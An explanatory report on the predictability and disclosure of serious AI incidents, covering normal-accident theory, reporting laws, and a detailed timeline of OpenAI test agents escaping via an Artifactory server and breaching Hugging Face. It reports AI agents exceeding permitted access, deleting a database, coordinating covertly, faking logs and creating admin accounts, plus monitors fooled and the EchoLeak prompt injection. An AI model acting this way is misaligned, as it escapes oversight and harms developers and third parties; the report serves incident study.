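# Are Serious AI Incidents Predictable, and Who Finds Out When They Happen?

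## What counts as a serious AI incident, and who can learn of it

A serious AI incident is one in which an AI system causes grave harm, nearly causes it, or acts outside its developer's control in the real world. Several became public in 2026. In the best known, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. How much outsiders learn about such an incident depends heavily on what the company chooses or is required to disclose.

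### Frontier models, agents and capability tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write, program, analyse data and do much else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, uses "frontier" in roughly this sense. Lawmakers need a definition they can measure. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) used in training, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

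An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer or the internet, with little or no human oversight. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a program will read the code, run it, edit it and try again until the bug is gone or it gives up. An agent's mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's wrong answers because some of its actions can't be undone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

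Developers test what a model can do with capability tests, which they usually call evaluations. A test gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a specially prepared computer system, and scores the results. Before testing an unreleased model, developers often switch off some of its safeguards. The two common kinds are training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. With the safeguards on, a low score could mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but refused.

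A model that usually refuses dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to answer them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared several 2024 models on questions about dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests and its GPT-4o with 50%, yet both reached 70–75% accuracy. Anyone who looked only at refusals would have rated o1 much safer and missed that it knew about as much as GPT-4o. Someone who steals the model or gets past its refusals can still obtain that knowledge. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends that tests meant to find the upper limit of risk use models without safeguards that suppress their abilities. How much effort testers should put into drawing out those abilities remains an open question, because some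 further improvement is always possible.

OpenAI (2026) gave the same reason for running its hacking test without the classifiers that protect its released products. It wanted to estimate the most that the models could do. In such a test, much of the protection comes from an isolated test environment meant to keep the model away from the internet and real systems. The test therefore combines a very strong model with unusually few restraints. Outsiders cannot observe it, because companies typically keep unsafeguarded versions of their models private.

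### Incidents, near misses and design choices

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classifies events by outcome in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). An event is an incident if it leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm but did not. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies or critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted.

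The EU's AI Act has a very similar list, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's narrower category, the "critical safety incident", mostly requires death, injury or very large damage. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an unsettled problem.

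Actual harm is a poor test of seriousness when the question is who finds out. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a law covering only massive damage or loss of life gives the government little information it would not already have. The government might still learn that an AI system was the cause, which is not always obvious from the damage. The definition at the head of this section therefore includes loss of control without harm, although "control" is hard to define. Here, a model acts outside its developer's control when it reaches systems or takes actions that the developer had tried to block. The phrase "in the real world" excludes escapes that stay inside a simulation. By this definition, the Hugging Face breach is a serious incident, however much damage it turns out to have caused.

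A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a model under test looks for a way onto the internet and the barrier holds, that is a near miss under any of the usual definitions. The definitions differ on how to classify cases where the barrier fails. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after it got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for computer code (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). This is only a hazard under the OECD's definition unless the post did damage, but it is already a serious incident under a definition based on control. Two honest counts of AI incidents could therefore differ on whether to include this event and many like it.

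Other industries collect data on near misses so they can learn from them without suffering serious harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the international aviation rules, which require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking rules, which treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

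Some incidents result from a harmful design choice, in a system running as its developer shipped it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) attributes this incident to training and notes that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had combined badly although each had looked beneficial alone. The harm may be as real as in a break-in, but anyone using the model could see the flattery, whereas a break-in during an internal test may leave no sign that the public can see.

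### Three audiences

News of an AI failure has three audiences, and it can reach any one of them without reaching the other two. The government with authority over the developer can investigate, order changes or warn others at risk. The public includes customers, independent researchers and people whose systems may be affected next. Other governments usually have little power over the developer, though the same models can reach their citizens and networks.

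Under California's law, the state government can learn of a serious AI incident without the public finding out. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but these reports are exempt from the public records act. From 2027 the office must produce yearly summaries for the legislature and the governor, using anonymised, aggregated information. Federal authorities may not learn of an incident either, because the law allows the office to share reports with them but does not require it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what states may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, because federal agencies would be the ones to act on a threat to national security.

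When a developer publishes an account of an incident on its website, officials may learn of it at the same time as everyone else. Foreign officials can also learn of an incident before domestic ones. Arnold and Llerena expected the European AI Office, which receives reports under the EU's AI Act, to obtain information useful to public safety in the United States. The Act allows the EU to share this information with outside countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Without such an agreement, the EU could know more about an American company's incident than the US government does.

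Disclosure delay is the time from when a developer or a state learns of an incident to when outsiders are told. It differs by audience, since a state agency might have a report within two weeks and the public a year later, or never. It doesn't include the time before the developer knows about the incident. If a company overlooks an incident in its own records for six months, then finds it and publishes the next day, its disclosure delay is one day. A short delay is therefore some evidence of a company's openness, but not of how closely it was watching for incidents.

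### How knowledge gets out

There are eight main routes:

- The developer publishes an account, or reports privately to an authority.
- The victim finds traces in its own systems and announces a breach, perhaps without knowing whose agent it was.
- Outside researchers come upon a flaw, or an agent's tracks, and tell the company or the public.
- Staff take the matter to an authority or a reporter, in some places with legal protection for whistleblowers.
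- Journalists piece an event together from documents, interviews and leaks.
- Regulators receive the reports that the law requires and, where they have the power, demand more.
- Courts compel the parties to a lawsuit to produce documents, some of which become public.
- Legislatures put questions in writing, hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

Nobody knows what share of incidents each route reveals. Kumar and colleagues' registry gives a partial picture, with 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and related systems from 2022 to September 2026. Of these, 285 were demonstrations by researchers or flaws reported to the vendor. They mostly showed what could go wrong, and only 5 involved actual harm. The remaining 202 were real-world attacks or failures with no attacker, and 179 of them involved harm.

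Public knowledge of these incidents also depends on a few observers. Kumar and colleagues counted 336 events in which a generative AI system itself acted, and a single website was the first source for 75 of them, none of which involved actual harm. The collection's compilers merged 115 duplicates from 602 candidate records, but they warn that such overlap cannot show how many events were never disclosed or never found.

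### Why the developer usually knows most

Most of these routes depend on the developer at some point, because it holds the best evidence. Ezell and colleagues say that to explain an agent's failure, an investigator needs logs of the agent's instructions, the pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions; documents on how the developer built and changed the system, and access to the system itself; and details of the tools. The developer or the company running the agent has most of this, while outsiders have very little.

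Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that made it possible to extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public notices described what could happen, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as hostile or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. The two faults probably need different repairs.

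An inquiry that starts late may also find that the logs have been deleted. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing.

Outsiders also cannot make up for the missing information by recreating the incident. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public. If the incident involved one of those systems, independent researchers cannot test it without the developer's permission. They also lack the staff's knowledge of what instructions the model had, how strong the barrier around it was meant to be, and whether anything similar had happened before.

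Disclosing an incident can hurt the company that discloses it. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), computer security reports usually assume that a malicious attacker exploited a weakness and that the system's operator was the victim. But a developer reporting that its own agent broke into someone else's computers has to name itself as the source of the attack. Arnold and Llerena add that under a mostly voluntary regime, companies that come forward face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Companies can have good reasons to stay silent, such as protecting trade secrets or not giving attackers instructions. Outsiders have trouble telling these reasons from embarrassment because the company is withholding the facts they would need to judge.

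The developer's information advantage over outsiders has limits. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Cloud providers, partner companies and customers may also each have only some of the warnings, and a victim will often know its own losses better than anyone else. The developer's advantage is greatest when an unreleased model fails in an internal test and no outsider notices the effects.

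### The two questions and the order of the cases

Are serious failures of advanced AI predictable, and in what sense? Expecting that some agent will eventually break out of a test is different from predicting which agent will do so, when, and whose systems it will enter. A related question is what determines whether governments and the public learn of a failure after it happens.

This report begins with the warnings that preceded 2026 and the theory of why complex systems have accidents. It then covers the year's incidents: the Hugging Face breach and the outside investigation of it, the events that Anthropic and Meta found by searching old records, and an incident involving a German wiki, which researchers and reporters made public. Next are the reporting laws and what legislators and attorneys general obtained. The final cases concern secrecy by states. They include the anthrax leak at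 Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and at Windscale in England, and the rules in China. The two U.S. cases concern a military strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and findings about cryptography.

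## Why serious failures were expected before they happened

Calling a failure predictable can mean that someone could tell that such failures will happen eventually, estimate how often they will happen, or say when and where the next one will be. Seismologists can say that a fault will produce large earthquakes and roughly how many to expect in a thousand years, but not when the next one will happen.

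Before the summer of 2026, several researchers and at least one AI company had published reasons to expect that AI agents would get out of their developers' control. Most of their arguments support only a claim about the kind of failure, not about particular events. For example, Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, invented scenarios such as a fleet of driverless taxis that brakes for a singer's face on bus advertisements. They wrote that these exact events might never happen, but that policymakers should expect many like them.

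### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The best-known argument that some accidents are inevitable comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, a secondary cooling circuit malfunctioned at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. The temperature of the primary coolant rose sharply and the reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve failed to close. The operators could not work out what was happening, and the core was severely damaged. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) adds that two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which confused the operators further.

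Perrow called this a normal accident, meaning one that arises from the structure of a system and so must be expected sooner or later, even if it is rare. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that such accidents are to be expected in any system that combines interactive complexity with tight coupling.

Interactive complexity means the parts of a system affect each other in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot observe directly. The operators of a reactor, for example, have to infer the state of the core from instruments that may be wrong, whereas a jam on an assembly line is visible and its effects are easy to trace. Tight coupling means the parts have no slack between them, so a change in one immediately affects the next.

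If a complex system has some slack, its operators have time to work out confusing faults. A simple, tightly coupled system may fail quickly, but its operators will usually understand the failure. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, several small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands them.

Safeguards added to prevent accidents can also cause them. As Maas explains in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018), every extra sensor, automatic shut-off or tripwire is one more part that can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly. It can also make the original fault harder to find. The valve that stuck at Three Mile Island, for example, was a safety device. People may also trust automatic protection so much that they take greater risks.

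Perrow argued that reorganising the staff doesn't solve the problem either. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central control, so that everyone responds quickly and in the same way, but it also needs the people closest to a problem to use their own judgement. Perrow thought a large organisation could not do both.

Perrow did not think that every disaster was a normal accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the 1999 edition of his book discusses the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion. He concluded that these involved serious management failures and were not inevitable. His theory therefore predicts that some accidents will still happen however well people manage a system. It does not predict how often, and a plant might run for decades before its first one.

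### Applying the theory to AI

Maas, a legal scholar, argued in 2018 that AI might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Nobody can formally prove how a neural network will behave or simulate every real situation, so after a failure it may be unclear whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or something else. Ordinary software adds its own errors, which past studies put at 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines of code. AI systems are also fast and often connected to many others, so a person monitoring them may be unable to stop an error in time.

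Maas expected incentives to make this worse. Staff working towards a release date have little reason to report an anomaly that looks minor, and companies may fear that sharing details of an incident will reveal how their system works. He expected less trouble where people carry out the AI's decisions slowly enough to notice errors, as in criminal sentencing, or where everyone involved wants safe operation, as in healthcare or transport. He thought neither exception applied to competitive settings such as warfare and hacking. This goes a little further than Perrow, because it implies that accidents will be more frequent in some uses of AI than in others.

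Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a scoring sheet that an analyst can fill in before anything goes wrong. The analyst records how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often a person checks it and how easily that person could correct a fault. The analyst also scores coupling, complexity and the worst damage a malicious person could do with the same controls. The analyst can use the result to judge which of two systems needs more attention, but it is not a probability.

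They also came close to describing the accidents of 2026. They wrote that researchers usually took no precautions against an AI escaping from a test, because nobody believed the AI of the day could do it, and that this was unwise. In 2018, an AI playing a video game had already found a bug that let it change its own score, and any program meant to confine an AI might have similar bugs.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, made the most general prediction, that AI systems would eventually have a normal accident. The systems were already complex, they argued, and would become tightly coupled as they spread and interacted directly with each other.

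None of this work examined a frontier developer's test systems, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of how its parts interact. The theory also fits AI agents imperfectly, because in Perrow's accidents several faults coincide by bad luck. An agent trying to complete a task can search for a combination of weaknesses that lets it through, and it can try thousands of times. This makes a breakout more likely than it would be by chance alone, but also less like a normal accident and more like a deliberate intrusion.

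*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as possible even when no single component has failed. An agent that cheats on a test, for example, may be doing just what its training rewarded.

### Organisations that avoid accidents

Some complex and tightly coupled systems have gone a remarkably long time without failing, even if such systems are bound to fail eventually. In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes this research as partly a reaction to Perrow.

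Such high-reliability organisations put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and avoid learning by trial and error as far as possible, according to a list that Williams and Yampolskiy take from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. They also address Perrow's dilemma about control by keeping goals and safety culture the same throughout the organisation while letting the people on the spot make the decisions.

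This is mainly a disagreement about frequency. Even if an accident is certain in the very long run, it may not happen during the system's working life. In one attempt to reconcile the two theories, Shrivastava and colleagues write that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" (quoted in Williams and Yampolskiy).

Both sides could cite the computerised early-warning systems of the Cold War as evidence. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), accidents with these systems caused numerous near-miss nuclear crises. Faults kept occurring, as Perrow would have expected, but none led to nuclear war.

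The main reply to high-reliability theory is that a good safety record makes staff complacent. They skip steps in written procedures, nothing goes wrong, and skipping becomes routine, which researchers call practical drift. The organisation can then no longer respond when an emergency suddenly requires everyone to act quickly and together. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that high-reliability theory describes an organisation while it stays disciplined, and Perrow's theory describes what can happen once discipline has slipped. Supporters of high-reliability theory can answer that such an organisation is no longer highly reliable, but if they say this after every accident, no accident can count as evidence against the theory.

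The theory is also hard to apply to frontier developers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that engineers understand nuclear reactors relatively well, while nobody has complete technical knowledge of deep learning systems. An aircraft carrier's crew can practise with the same equipment for years, but developers replace their models every few months and learn much of what a new one does by trying it. Dietterich argues that people and AI must work together as a high-reliability organisation wherever errors could be catastrophic. He was describing what safety would require, not showing that any AI company has achieved it.

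### What tests had shown by May 2026

By the spring of 2026, people had direct evidence as well as theoretical reasons to expect serious failures. In April, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and behaviour. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from an isolated test environment and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

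The test instructed the model to escape, so the escape shows what the model could do but is little evidence of what it would do unprompted. The posting is better evidence of a tendency to exceed instructions. Anthropic also stressed that the model had not gained access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a model. It would need them to run independently of the company.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it stopped every other user's similar jobs despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

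These incidents surprised Anthropic. It had held the model back for 24 hours of safety testing before letting it work as an agent on internal systems, which it had not done with earlier models. The testers found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them. Its automated tests poorly imitated long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred.

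Tests of the model's tendencies had suggested that it was safer than its predecessors. The added risk came from its greater skill and from how people used it. Because the model was usually reliable, staff gave it more access and checked on it less often. This looks much like the complacency that critics of high-reliability theory describe, and it developed within the model's first weeks or months of use.

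In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used these models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

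METR concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible over the following months. Of the forecasts discussed here that were published before July 2026, this is the closest to having a date.

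The assessment drew on a collection of cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of the companies' models.
- 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, of which 13 concerned Mythos Preview.
- 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its permitted role and acted deceptively. The list cannot show how often such behavior occurs. For the cases from its own tests, METR chose those that seemed interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Anthropic's large share of the cases may reflect how much it publishes. METR also says it can't rule out much worse incidents that the companies did not report or did not notice.

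METR was fairly optimistic that people would usually notice an out-of-control agent quickly, as long as someone was monitoring it. In none of the 44 cases did an agent effectively disable its monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them if the companies had applied it. To test Anthropic's monitors, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But an AI would have had to plan the attack in its written reasoning, and a monitor reading the researcher's equivalent notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

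### The claim that the risks were hypothetical

Two years earlier, California had debated whether dangers of this sort were real enough to justify a law. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to Mission Local (2026), it would have required them to assess whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, pay for yearly outside audits, and keep the ability to shut their models down.

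On August 15, 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill. They said it was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable problems such as misinformation and deepfakes (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Zoe Lofgren, who led the group, had already written to Wiener that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

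These letters advise waiting for better evidence, which makes sense only if nothing very serious was likely to happen in the meantime. They therefore imply a forecast. They don't explicitly predict that AI agents would stay under control, since "hypothetical" describes the evidence available in 2024. In a further letter four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) nevertheless supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers and praised its public reporting requirements.

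Four professors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argued the opposite in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They conceded that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called the risks probable. They saw a real possibility that, without proper precautions, some catastrophic risks would emerge within years rather than decades.

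Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, which a California Assembly document quotes, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill would impose strict standards on large models even when they performed basic functions.

After the Hugging Face breach, Mission Local asked the eight signatories whether they had changed their minds. Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna argued that regulation should be federal and blamed the breach on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Most of the others declined to comment or did not reply. Wiener said he and his allies had been right.

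He has a good case on loss of control, which was no longer hypothetical by then. But the catastrophes the bill was mainly written to prevent had still not happened. Khanna could prefer federal law and still take the risk seriously, so his lack of regret is weak evidence of what he now expects.

### The forecasts against the summer of 2026

The table compares these forecasts mainly with the Hugging Face breach, the best documented of the summer's incidents. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The timings come from The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

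| Forecast or assumption | Source | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may escape from tests | Williams and Yampolskiy | OpenAI's agents reached the internet and an outside company | Correct |
| Agents misbehave to complete tasks, without seeking lasting power | Anthropic, METR | The agents wanted the answers to a test | Correct |
| There may be few warning shots | Maas | Anthropic and METR had described dozens by May | Wrong |
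| Errors may spread too fast for people to stop | Maas | The attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days | Mostly wrong |
| Routine monitoring could catch misbehaving agents | METR | OpenAI took at least a week to realise what its models had done | Doubtful |
| More robust rogue deployments will soon be more plausible | METR | Hundreds of agents joined the attack, but their ability to resist a shutdown is unclear | Partly correct |
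| Some catastrophic risks could emerge within years | Bengio and colleagues | No mass casualties | Open |
| The most extreme risks are hypothetical | Members of Congress | Agents got out of control, without a catastrophe | Partly overtaken |

The forecasts were most accurate about the kind of failure and the agents' apparent motive, and less accurate about how people would respond. Maas worried that accidents would happen too fast for anyone to intervene, but two and a half days is plenty of time to stop an attack that someone has noticed. He was also wrong to expect few warnings, although one reason he gave, that operators may not recognise a near miss, fits the events better.

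METR's expectation about monitoring is harder to judge because it depended on the companies applying the monitoring. The breach could mean that OpenAI did not watch closely enough, or that its monitors failed. No agent in the 44 cases had erased evidence from its logs, but according to Mission Local, the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of theirs. A monitor that relies on these logs may be less dependable than METR's spring evidence suggested.

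No forecaster in the table gave a rate for breaches of outside systems, or named the victim or the company that would lose control of its agents. Anthropic had published a rate for a different behaviour, clear attempts to cover up rule-breaking, which it found in fewer than one in a million transcripts of its programming tool. The first estimate of incidents per test run came after the summer's discoveries, when developers searched their old records.

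The breach also may not have been a normal accident in Perrow's sense. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If its staff could have prevented the breach by acting on that warning, it was a failure of management, like Bhopal and Challenger. It would still have been predictable, but for a different reason.

### Hindsight and forecasts without dates

Almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards. Arnold and Toner made this point about Challenger and Chernobyl, and it also applies to AI. Someone who knows about the Hugging Face breach can search years of warnings, pick out the ones that resemble it and ignore the rest. Using only forecasts published before July 2026, and counting the misses, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the forecasts in the table are still a selection from a very large literature.

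Better evidence comes from what people did before they knew the outcome. In April, Anthropic urged outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause harm that was hard to reverse. METR and the four companies spent months working on the possibility of rogue agents before the public had heard of a case like Hugging Face. These were burdensome precautions against a danger they thought was real. The danger had not always seemed obvious, since Williams and Yampolskiy described the opposite belief as normal in 2021.

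A different weakness of a forecast without a date is that it can never be disproved. If nothing had gone wrong by 2040, Bianchi and colleagues could still have said that an accident was only a matter of time. The word "hypothetical" has a similar problem, because people can apply it to any catastrophe that has not yet happened, however many smaller incidents have occurred.

Researchers can still test some forecasts that give no date by checking what else they imply. If Maas is right, accidents should be rarer where people carry out an AI's decisions slowly than where the AI acts immediately in a competitive setting. To check this, researchers would need to count the accidents in each setting and measure how much people use AI there. Public registries contain only the accidents that someone disclosed, so nobody can yet make the comparison properly.

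A forecast about the kind of failure is enough to justify keeping good logs, monitoring test runs and deciding in advance whom to notify. But staff cannot tell from such a forecast which test to stop, so they also need warning signs from their own systems. OpenAI had some of these weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

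## OpenAI and Hugging Face: what was known, and when it was disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public that month, and the other was a research prototype it never intended to release. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software. Agents running on the two models got out of their isolated test environment through flaws in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Between July 11 and July 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face to get information about the test.

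By then, some of OpenAI's staff had known for more than six weeks that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

### The damage

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also collected keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a released product.

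The intrusion was deep but had little effect on customers. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune's Emily Forlini that the agents issued every destructive cloud command with a setting that only simulates the result (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

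OpenAI was also a victim. On July 19, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's systems, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

### Who knew what, and when

The table relies mainly on OpenAI's technical report, which is the only detailed account of what happened inside the company before July 16.

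| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. More agents join in, and the server becomes a message board. | Apparently no one |
| About May 26 | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet. | An internal OpenAI team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. | On-call security staff |
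| July 5 | After Artifactory crashes, OpenAI opens a security incident and finds that someone has taken administrator control of the server. | Incident responders and their leaders |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion within days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach. | The public and law enforcement, but not whose agents they were |
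| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. It begins to stop the tests. | OpenAI's security team |
| July 20 | The two companies connect their investigations. | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. | The public |
| July 28–29 | OpenAI adds details and names its outside reviewers. | The public |
| August 5 | OpenAI describes the events since May at Black Hat, a security conference. | The public |
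| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report. | The public |

### Why the warning signs did not add up

The team that noticed the problem in late May saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In its August accounts, OpenAI identified the team only as "an internal team" and did not say whether the team had told anyone else.

The on-call staff learned more on June 27, when they looked into an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. They worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run, even though they had already established that the agents were using the server in ways OpenAI had not intended. Perhaps this seemed reasonable because a hacking test will naturally set off hacking alarms.

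On July 5, responders working on a crashed server found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and built a replacement server. The next day they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about it or see why communication between the agents mattered.

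Without this information, the responders took the incident for a software flaw and repaired it as one. Rebuilding the server also erased the agents' messages, but it could not change what the prototype had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while the message board and internet access were available. The tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day and had built a new message board by that afternoon.

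Someone reading the agents' written reasoning could have connected these observations, because the agents were very explicit about what they were doing. OpenAI had automated monitors that read such reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. In August, OpenAI estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In October, it replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). This result is encouraging but limited, because a system built after an incident should be expected to detect it.

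An alert also does little good if nobody stops the run, as happened on June 27. OpenAI's August plan told responders to pause activity in severe cases unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's complaint describes an agent that escaped during a training run on September 20. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before a person intervened.

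Executives may have had an even earlier warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. The employees had identified the gap in monitoring that later let the agents work unnoticed, though their emails were about monitoring in general and did not predict this breach.

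The breach looks more like a failure of management than a normal accident in Perrow's sense. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which would fit Perrow's account. However, the message board and the unauthorised internet access had existed for weeks, and at least two groups of staff had seen them. Better communication between these groups might have prevented the breach. Connecting their observations was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight, but both groups had seen agents do things that OpenAI had tried to block or had never intended.

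### How the victim's disclosure shaped events

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses AI to pick out important signals. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, three days after the attack ended. The notice described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. The company thought someone might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. It did not suggest that an AI developer had lost control of a test. It advised users to replace their access tokens and had already reported the incident to law enforcement.

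OpenAI first responded to the breach on July 17, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

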